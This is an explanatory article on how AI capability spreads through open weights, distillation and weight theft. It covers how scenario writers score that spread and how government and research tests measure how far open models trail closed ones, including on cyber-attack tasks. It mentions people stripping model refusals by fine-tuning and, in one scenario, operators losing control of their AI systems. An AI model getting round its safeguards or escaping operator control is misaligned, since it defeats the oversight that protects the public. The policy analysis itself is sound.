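# Model openness and the spread of AI capability as a variable in AI scenarios

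## What spreads when AI capability spreads

Capability diffusion, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the spread of the ability to run or build a system of a given capability beyond the developer that first reached it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models at any given time, called the frontier. Other developers usually match a frontier model later, and the public may then be able to download something as good. The delay varies in length, and it can end for everyone at once or only for a single rival company or government.

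Anyone who writes an AI scenario assumes some delay between one company having a capability and that capability becoming widely available, often without saying so. If only one company can run a model that helps design a pathogen, a government can concentrate on that company. If anyone can download an equally capable model six months later, the government has six months to prepare laboratories and hospitals.

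### Weights and what it takes to run them

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Training takes a lot of resources, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. But the result is a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. A capability can therefore spread much faster than the money and expertise that produced it.

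A model's weights can't be used on their own. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into its weights and other parameters, its architecture (the plan for combining those numbers) and its inference code (the program that runs the model to produce an answer). Running the model also requires chips with enough memory to hold it. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a March 2023 post in which a user reported that the smallest version of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, ran in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. That version had 7 billion weights and the largest had 65 billion, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item on the DeepLearning.AI site. At two bytes per weight, 7 billion weights fill 14 gigabytes and 65 billion fill 130, before any working memory. The small model therefore fits on one high-end consumer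 graphics card, while the large one needs several.

Models that the public can download vary widely in size. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main repository for such models, some were about 400 times larger than others. A model that anyone can download may therefore be one that very few people can run at home.

The chips and electricity needed to run a model depend on how it is used. A person asking one question at a time needs one machine, while a company serving a million customers, or a state running ten thousand copies at once, needs a data centre and enough power to supply it. Users without chips can rent them. For example, the Californian company Fireworks AI gives developers access to open models on its own systems, according to Inc. Russia. A hardware shortage is therefore a weaker barrier for small users than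 it first appears, but it remains a serious one for anyone who wants to operate at scale.

Skill and surrounding software make up the rest. Somebody has to install the model, adapt it to the task and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a company's files. These additions affect what the model can do, so two groups with identical weights may get quite different capabilities out of them. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British policymakers, even a marked slowdown in AI progress would likely leave room for gains from new ways of integrating AI systems and turning them into products.

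### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Users send requests to the developer's service through an app or an interface for other programs (an API). The developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Most of the leading American models, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed.

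An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Modification usually means fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on new data. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, and Özcan and colleagues point out that users can remove a model's built-in refusals this way, sometimes unintentionally. A developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them. Licence terms offer limited protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

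Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative defines the term more strictly. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share but must describe it. Many models that their makers call open do not meet this definition, including Meta's Llama, as The Decoder noted when the definition came out.

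The spread of AI capability involves two abilities, running a system and building one. Publishing a model's weights lets others run and adapt that model. Publishing the code and information about the training data as well teaches them how to build the next one. For most questions about misuse, the weights matter most, because a person who wants to use a model for harm does not need to reproduce it from scratch. The ability to build matters more for how many countries or companies can keep up with the frontier.

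### Three diffusion routes

A capability can reach new hands through open release, through replication or through the theft of weights.

Open release is the simplest case. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that solves problems by working through intermediate steps. Everyone with suitable hardware gains from such a release, including rival laboratories, small firms, university researchers, criminals, and the people who defend against criminals. The developer's foreign competitors can also benefit. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* reported that a Chinese model had helped contain a cyber incident caused by OpenAI's own models.

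Replication means that a second developer builds a model of matching capability. The developer may rely entirely on its own research or take a shortcut through distillation, which means using a stronger model's outputs to help train another model (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). The most prominent allegation appears in a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies claim that one of the six, Moonshot AI, drew significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train its own Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese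 AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

These accusations come from one side of a rivalry, and China has publicly rejected them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The practice is not limited to China. Engadget also reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train his company xAI's models. Replication initially benefits one competitor, the firm that did the copying.

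Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model at full quality, without having to train it. The fear is mostly about China. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, describes letters in which the American congressman Ro Khanna asked five leading companies for data on attempts to steal their weights. Khanna argued that one successful theft by China could wipe out the American lead. According to the report, few such thefts are known.

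In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI twice, the second time through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of its development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes the first attack to a financially motivated group and lists datasets and other AI-related data among the losses. Inc. Russia's account of the company's statement also lists model weights. The case shows that weights can be exposed through a model host's own suppliers, but Fireworks serves open models to developers, so this is quite different from the theft of a frontier laboratory's closed model.

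Whoever obtains a capability may pass it on, so the people who gain from it can change after the first step. Meta's LLaMA is an early example. Meta had intended it for approved researchers, but in March 2023 a user of the internet forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package. Vice called this the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. The leak required no break-in by a state, and it made the model available to anyone with a download client. DeepSeek's R1 may be another case in which capability spread by two routes in succession. If the American agencies are right, DeepSeek first distilled closed American models for its own benefit and then published the result for anyone to use. A scenario writer should therefore consider both who receives the capability first by each route and where it goes next.

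### Diffusion, adoption and concentration

Adoption is how widely people and firms use AI. It is easily confused with diffusion, but the two can change separately. According to the Government Office for Science, OpenAI's ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. This growth in adoption did not by itself add to diffusion, because it gave none of these users the ability to run the model on their own machines, and OpenAI could have cut off any of them. The LLaMA leak, by contrast, increased diffusion with little adoption at first. Within days, anybody with a suitable graphics card could run the model, but the first to do so were mainly enthusiasts trying out prompts.

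The users of a popular open-weight model are hard to count. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company that runs a model on its own servers has no account with the developer and does not appear in the developer's usage statistics. Adoption figures that rely on the large commercial services therefore understate the use of open models.

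A third quantity is concentration at the frontier, meaning the number of firms or countries that lead. Capability can spread quickly even when that number is low. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Early in the year, OpenAI and DeepSeek announced models of comparable ability, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open-weight. Some months later, OpenAI and Anthropic released closed models that were clearly better than their predecessors. Shortly afterwards, DeepSeek updated R1 and nearly caught up. Counting leaders in the middle of that sequence would have shown a highly concentrated field, with two closed firms ahead, even though anyone could download a model only a few months behind theirs.

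The leader can also change without any change in public access. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a new version of a widely cited index of model performance, but thezvi complained in *AI #192* that outsiders could not yet use it. The frontier had moved, but adoption and diffusion had not yet followed.

British officials expect a similar mixture to last to 2030, with the frontier market still highly concentrated and capabilities behind the frontier becoming cheap and widely available. Yet their scenario framework combines the two features in a single scale from 1 to 5 for "distribution and model access", separate from the scale for adoption. At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier and closed models far outperform open ones; at 5, many compete and open models are about as capable as closed ones. A world of two dominant firms with open models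 close behind would fall near 1 for concentration and near 5 for open models. A score of 3 would hide that combination, so a scenario writer who cares about misuse does better to record the number of leaders and the speed of diffusion separately.

### Scenarios and scenario axes

A forecast attaches a probability to a stated event, such as a 30 per cent chance that an open-weight model will match today's best closed model within a year. A scenario describes one plausible future in enough detail for a planner to test a policy against it. Planners write several at once and don't have to say which is most likely. The Government Office for Science says its five scenarios are not predictions, gives no likelihoods for them, and expects the real future to include elements of each.

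The case for scenarios in this field rests partly on the weak record of forecasts, which the research group Convergence Analysis reviews in a post on scenario planning. One analysis of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress found that participants narrowly beat chance. Other analysts, using a different set of questions, rated forecasters' performance higher but agreed that questions about AI tend to be harder than most. In a later tournament on existential risks, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) debated for months, but their views on AI did not converge. Convergence Analysis still treats the two methods as complements, because scenarios help identify which questions are worth forecasting. For example, if a policy works in three scenarios and fails in a fourth, it is worth forecasting how likely the fourth is.

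A scenario is a combination of uncertain features of the world, each set to a particular value. These features are called scenario axes, and each added axis multiplies the number of combinations. For their first set of scenarios, in 2023, the British team chose five axes with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, reached a shortlist of 13, and let experts vote for the final five. Kilian and colleagues, in a paper summarised by Convergence Analysis, used 14 axes and got more than 15 million combinations, too many for a person to examine one by one.

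Every axis therefore has a drawback, and planners need a test for which ones to keep. The British team kept factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain. An uncertain factor with little consequence fails this test. For example, it is hard to predict which company will top a performance index next March, but knowing the answer wouldn't change what a hospital planner does. A consequential factor that is close to settled should instead be a fixed assumption in every scenario. Which factors pass also depends on who is using the scenarios. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own use, it stopped treating AI capability as a variable and assumed it would be high, because the department mainly wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI.

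How AI capability will spread is uncertain because it depends on decisions that several parties have yet to make. Developers may stop publishing weights. American companies may succeed in blocking distillation, which would also slow the supply of open models if, as the House Homeland Security Committee maintains, much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Past measurements are also inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and describe the releases that followed as mixed signals.

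Two of the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", come close to a controlled comparison of the effects of wider access. Both score 1 for capability in 2030, with nearly the same description of what AI systems can do. Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and 4 for security, while Open Frontier scores 5 for distribution and 2 for security. Defenders generally keep pace with attackers in Slow Burn, but widespread access lets malicious users get ahead of defenders in Open Frontier. The comparison is imperfect because adoption is also higher in Open Frontier, and the lower security score is a judgement by the scenario's writers and the experts they consulted, which later evidence could overturn. But a policymaker who accepted that judgement would plan quite differently for the two scenarios, even though the best AI system in each is about equally capable.

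## Turning diffusion into a scenario variable

Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ by two points on distribution, and a policymaker who plans differently for the two worlds relies partly on that difference. Such scores are useful only if another writer, given the same description of a world, would assign the same ones.

### How the British scale developed

The Government Office for Science published the first British scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), although its team had developed them in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. With advice from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them under five axes. It then checked each extreme outcome against every other to cut the 32 combinations to 13, and the experts voted on those.

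The team called its diffusion axis "Ownership, access and constraints". At the "controlled access" end, large technology companies own most models, users reach them through an API, each model needs heavy investment and computing power, and chips and data are scarce. At the "open access" end, start-ups and open-source developers play a larger role, more people run models locally, and chips and data are plentiful. This definition mixes an outcome (who can use AI) with one of its possible causes (how much a model costs to develop). If training remains extremely expensive but a rich company publishes its model's weights, one scorer could call the world controlled because of the cost and another could call it open because of the release.

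In its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science fixed part of this problem. It moved "constraints" to the capability axis, because it saw a more direct link there, and renamed the remainder "Distribution and model access". It also separated job losses from adoption, so that a writer can describe a world with heavy AI use and few layoffs. The new set therefore has six axes, each with a scale from 1 to 5.

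At 1 on the distribution scale, a few hold the frontier, open models are far behind, and high costs and "contained releases" limit the public's use of the best systems. At 5, many share the frontier, open models are about level with it, and everyone can afford and use the best systems. These end points mark what the team considered plausible for 2030, given the state of AI in 2026, so a 3 in this set may not mean the same as a 3 in a set written three years later.

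| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Leading developers | Open-weight models | Cost and public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | US narrowly ahead, China increasingly competitive | Gap has narrowed | Price competition keeps AI affordable |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | US, European and Chinese firms compete | Gap has narrowed significantly | Affordable |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Several US companies | Gap has partially narrowed | Limited computing power restricts access to the best systems |
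| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two US companies | About 18 months behind | Affordable for most uses |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | One US public-private partnership, with China close behind | Notable developers have stopped releasing them | Public about 6 months behind the frontier |

In Open Frontier, the only scenario with a 5, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips after 2028 and AI progress slows. Closed models still lead in research, but most businesses don't need them and switch to open-weight models that are cheaper and require less computing power. The leading companies lose much of their value, which sets off a wider market correction. By 2030, American, European and Chinese firms share the market, and Chinese systems are the default in most other regions. Outside researchers can examine open models more thoroughly, but criminals can remove their safeguards. Governments and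 criminal groups use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of their own systems.

### Problems with a single score

A scenario can be near one end of the distribution scale for competition and near the other for public access. Transformation Economy has the lowest possible score, which fits its two dominant companies and its 18-month gap. But AI in that world is affordable for most purposes, and an AI worker costs much less than a human one. On price alone, the scenario belongs nearer the other end.

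Take-Off's score of 2 is harder to explain. The US government gets the leading systems first, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Yet the score is a point higher than that of Transformation Economy, where private companies already sell the leading systems to most users. The team may have scored Take-Off higher because China is close behind the United States, or because the public's wait is fairly short. However, that six-month wait is for a service that the partnership can withdraw, while the 18-month wait in Transformation Economy is for weights that anyone can keep. Open-weight models lag further behind than before in Take-Off, but the scenario gives no figure for the lag.

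Even the team's own documents give different distribution scores for the Slow Burn scenario. The scenario's narrative gives a 3, as does the web edition's description of the Government Office for Science chart, but an annex comparing the new scenarios with the old ones gives a 2. This may be a drafting error, but the scale describes only its two ends, so its wording doesn't settle which number is right.

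The scale also has no obvious place for theft. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a frontier model, two organisations would hold it instead of one, but the price and the gap between open and closed models would stay the same. The 2023 report treated a leak of frontier models as a "wildcard", an unlikely shock that policymakers could use to test their plans. That is reasonable for a sudden public leak, but a scenario writer also needs a way to record a theft that benefits a single government.

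### An axis that counts developers

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, part of the Advanced AI: Possible Futures project, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. It sorts the scenarios by whether automated AI research produces rapid progress or progress stays gradual, and by whether a single dominant actor develops advanced AI ("centralised") or several actors compete ("decentralised").

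The centralised-decentralised axis describes who builds advanced AI, whereas the British scale also covers who else can obtain it. A writer who treats "decentralised" as another word for "widely available" will therefore misjudge some scenarios. In Transformation Economy, two companies lead and neither dominates alone. Read literally, the Centre's definition makes this world decentralised, although it has the lowest distribution score on the British scale. Conversely, a single company might be two years ahead of every rival and publish the weights of each new model immediately. Development would be centralised, but anyone with enough hardware could run the best model in the world.

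The Centre for Future Generations' method is more precise than its two headline axes. According to its methodology, the Centre began with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer. A parameter had to matter for major decisions and be as causally independent of the others as possible. Protection against the theft of weights failed the second test because it matters mainly through its effect on which models leak and which countries catch up. This rule is useful for defining diffusion, because the variable should record how far a capability has spread by any route, and theft is only one route.

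Three of the nine parameters concern diffusion or competition:

- "Powerful open-weight models" is true if the public can obtain the weights of at least one model whose training took more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (individual calculations).
- "Clear front-runner" is true if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- "Narrow US AI leadership margin over China" is true if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

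Two readers of the same scenario could usually agree on these answers. Exact definitions also make hidden assumptions easier to spot. For example, the Centre ruled out worlds with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American margin, unless an international agreement coordinates development. But both conditions would hold if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else, so the exclusion depends on the assumption that any clear front-runner will be American.

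The compute threshold for open-weight models works less well. In the Centre's own Plateau scenario, the largest public models pass 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. Once a developer publishes a model above the threshold, the answer stays "yes" even if closed models later get years ahead. The threshold would also miss a smaller model that distillation has made just as capable.

The Centre left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policy, and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. As a result, a policymaker can't use the scenarios to find out what separates a world where powerful open models cause disaster from one where they don't.

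### Four measurable parts

A scenario writer can replace the single score with four quantities: the open-weight lag, the replication cost, the number of actors able to run the model, and whether its safeguards survive. All four should refer to the same capability on the same date, such as "can do most of the tasks of a remote office worker" on 1 January 2030.

The open-weight lag is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Both models should be measured on the same test. When developers hold models back, counting from public release understates the lag. In Take-Off, the understatement is about six months, so an open-weight model that matches the closed one a year after its release is about 18 months behind.

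Replication cost is what a second developer must spend to match the capability once it exists. The writer should state it as a sum of money in a given year and note whether the developer can learn from the original model's outputs. Two worlds may have the same lag today but very different replication costs. If matching the frontier costs $10 million, dozens of companies could shorten the lag next year, but at $10 billion the lag may depend on the decisions of one or two companies that can afford to compete and are willing to publish.

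The number of actors able to run the model includes every organisation or person with both the weights and enough computing power. It excludes customers who use a closed model through the developer's service, because the developer can cut them off. A rough figure is enough, such as one, ten, a thousand or a million. A secret theft would raise the number from one to two without changing the open-weight lag. The writer should also state the scale of use, since many more actors can run one copy of a model than can run ten thousand.

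Safeguards survive if someone who has the model can't easily remove them without making it less capable. Whether they survive needs its own entry because a published model may be safe for a while and then become dangerous without any further release. The Centre's list has a parameter for guardrails against misuse, but it covers closed models and biological design tools, not what happens to an open-weight model after strangers start modifying it.

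The number of frontier developers and the price of AI services still matter, but they belong on separate axes. The number of developers is most relevant to the balance of power between countries and companies, and price is most relevant to adoption. If a scenario doesn't give enough information for one of the four entries, the scorer should write "not stated" rather than guess. Two people can then score the scenario separately and compare their answers. If they disagree, either the definition or the scenario needs to be more specific.

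### Scoring two published scenarios

Transformation Economy and "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings to the Centre's Plateau scenario, both give a figure for the open-weight lag. In Decentralised mayhem, the fictional company FrontierAI makes an unexpected breakthrough in 2027 with an AI agent that can work reliably for long periods. Competitors learn its methods by hiring away its researchers. Four months after the breakthrough, another company, OmniAI, unveils a comparable open-weight model. OmniAI adds new safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning and withholds the software that turns the model into an agent. Open-source groups soon write their own version of that software. In December 2027, a research collective breaks the safeguards without reducing the model's performance, and unrestricted copies begin to circulate.

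| | Transformation Economy, 1 January 2030 | Decentralised mayhem, 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does most tasks of a remote worker | Works reliably as an agent for long periods |
| Open-weight lag | About 18 months | About 4 months |
| Replication cost | Not stated, but only two companies can sustain the necessary training | Not stated, but within reach of at least one open-weight developer |
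| Actors able to run the model | Probably two companies | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Do safeguards survive? | Mostly, while the models stay closed | No |

The choice of date strongly affects the first column. Transformation Economy's leading models reach the stated capability "from 2029 onwards". If that happens in January 2029 and the 18-month lag holds, open-weight models will reach the same capability in July 2030. Closed models will have improved by then, so the gap will still be 18 months and the British score will still be 1. But anyone with enough hardware will be able to run a system that does most remote work. This might matter little to a labour ministry, because companies could already buy the same capability as a service, but a security agency would need to know the date in advance.

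The four quantities can also move in different directions. In 2028, the governments in Decentralised mayhem ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the ban works, the open-weight lag for new capabilities will grow, but the ban will not reduce the number of people who can run the 2027 model, since they already have copies. A single distribution score could not represent both outcomes.

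Neither scenario states a replication cost, which makes it hard to judge how long either situation could last. In Transformation Economy, the two leaders' position depends on training being expensive. If a new method made training ten times cheaper, several of their struggling competitors might be able to return to the frontier. A policymaker would need the replication cost to test how sensitive the scenario is to such a change.

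### How the pace of progress affects the lag

Scenario axes should be independent, as the Government Office for Science notes in its glossary, so that writers can set one without determining another. Diffusion and capability aren't fully independent. The British team argues that slower progress may give open-weight developers time to catch up, and that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow.

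A simple calculation illustrates the second argument. Suppose the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles every D months, and open models are L months behind. The best closed model can then handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the best open one. With a six-month lag and a doubling time of six months, the closed model handles tasks twice as long. With the same lag but a doubling time of two years, it handles tasks only about 19 per cent longer.

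This applies to competition, where companies and armies care about how much better their systems are than a rival's, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a specific danger. If hospitals have six months to prepare before a model that can help design a pathogen becomes widely available, they have the same six months whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. This period is called the adaptation buffer. The British team similarly observes that a three-month lag can matter in a race between developers but mean almost nothing for adoption across society. A scenario should therefore give both the lag in months and the difference in capability it represents.

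The argument that slow progress narrows the gap is weaker. The team says that narrowing isn't guaranteed, and that the gap has recently shrunk despite rapid progress. The effect depends largely on why progress slows. A shortage of chips could leave only the richest companies able to train new models, which would widen the gap. A more severe shortage could stop those companies too and let everyone else catch up. Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, partly because computing power is limited, but Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and Open Frontier scores 5.

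Assumptions about dependence also influence which scenarios a team writes. In 2023, the British experts thought that low capability fitted best with open access and high capability with controlled access. The final set still included two exceptions, "AI Disappoints", which scored 1 for both, and "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for both. The 2026 team merged the second of these into Take-Off, which scores 2 for distribution. It also reduced capability from 3 to 1 when it turned "AI Wild West" into Open Frontier.

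In the 2026 set, no scenario with a capability score above 1 now scores above 3 for distribution. This follows from a plausible view of how capability and distribution are related, but the team's own evidence for that view is mixed. A health department that wants to test its plans against highly capable models that anyone can download would have to write that scenario itself.

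## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

A health department writing that scenario would need to know how long a capability takes to move from a closed model to one anyone can download. Estimates made in 2026 range from just over three months to about eight. Some of that variation reflects real differences between models and skills, but much of it comes from how researchers define and measure the lag.

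### Months behind and points behind

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They can state the gap between open and closed models horizontally, as the months since a closed model first reached the open model's score, or vertically, as the difference in points between the open model and the best current closed model.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives both figures for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had matched that score 3.4 months earlier, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, stood at 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind, or nine points behind.

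If progress is steady, a simple approximation links the two:

gap in points ≈ lag in months × pace in points per month

If the best closed models gain one point a month, an open model that is six months behind is also about six points behind. This approximation fails when the frontier jumps. If a company released a closed model tomorrow that beat the current leader by five points, the gap in points would immediately widen by five, but the lag in months would stay the same because the open model would still match the same older closed model. The lag in months therefore describes how quickly open developers caught up with earlier models, but it doesn't predict how long they will take to match the newest one.

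### Why eight points came out as four months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and GPT-5.5 scores 158. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

These two figures seem inconsistent. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, so a rise of 8 points should take 6.4 to 6.9 months. A slower pace would make the mismatch larger. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 a year later. At that rate of about 12 points a year, 8 points would take about eight months.

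Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defined catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, so an open model that was probably worse could still count.

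The 8-point figure includes no such allowance because it is the average difference between the best scores. When the researchers required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. At 14 to 15 points a year, six months equals 7 to 7.5 points, within their 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The lag also depends on which model the researcher starts from. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The lag is five months if the researcher starts from Kimi K2.6 and looks back to Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to pass its score. Starting from GPT-5 and looking forward gives more than eight months, because no open-weight model beat its score until Kimi K2.6. Planners preparing for a particular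 closed model's capability need the forward-looking figure, although a difference of one or two points is well within the index's margin of error.

Epoch AI had estimated the average lag for January 2023 to October 2025 at 3.5 months, which it rounded to three in its headline. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average gap was 7 points. The gap sometimes closed, as in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open developers are falling behind, because the earlier interval includes four months and the researchers changed their method.

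### General capability in American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs its own tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran it on rented servers. It found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

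CAISI combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, so a model gets more credit for solving hard tasks. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91 per cent of the time.

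In April 2026, CAISI had put another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. That is twice Epoch AI's average, but CAISI assessed one model, while Epoch AI followed whichever open-weight model was best on each day and used the lenient test for catching up. Epoch AI's stricter figure of six months matches CAISI's result for GLM-5.2.

The size of the gap also varied greatly between benchmarks. CAISI reported these scores, in per cent:

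| Benchmark | Available to developers? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

All three models score so close to full marks on the mathematics test that it barely distinguishes them. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this benchmark. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests. But PortBench is also harder, so these scores can't show how much of the difference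 comes from tuning.

### Cyber capability

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most detailed study of the lag in a single field. Researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years of experience.

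At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. In the institute's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI also measured how well models carry out a long attack without help. In its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has few such networks.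 A model may also stall because it can't keep to a long plan, even if it has the technical skill to complete the next step.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens per run. For the price of one Opus run, a user could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lag might therefore be shorter at equal spending, at least on tasks where the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

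AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is how long open developers took to match closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The institute cautions that its figure is not a prediction of how soon open-weight models will match these two models.

In the next test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average. That was further than GLM-5.2, which had reached step 11, but not as far as the best American models, which averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome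 browser, the most capable models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August, and estimates of its lag differ. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it 6 to 7 months behind on a version of the ECI that covers only cyber tasks. NIST estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Other tests also suggest gaps of different sizes. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, close to the 14 per cent it measured for Mythos. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. Open-weight models seem closer to the frontier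 in finding and exploiting single flaws than in carrying out a long attack.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Benchmark results can make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. A model may also have seen the answers in training. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, code the model recalled contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models may memorise code too, so we can't infer from this result how much longer the true lag is.

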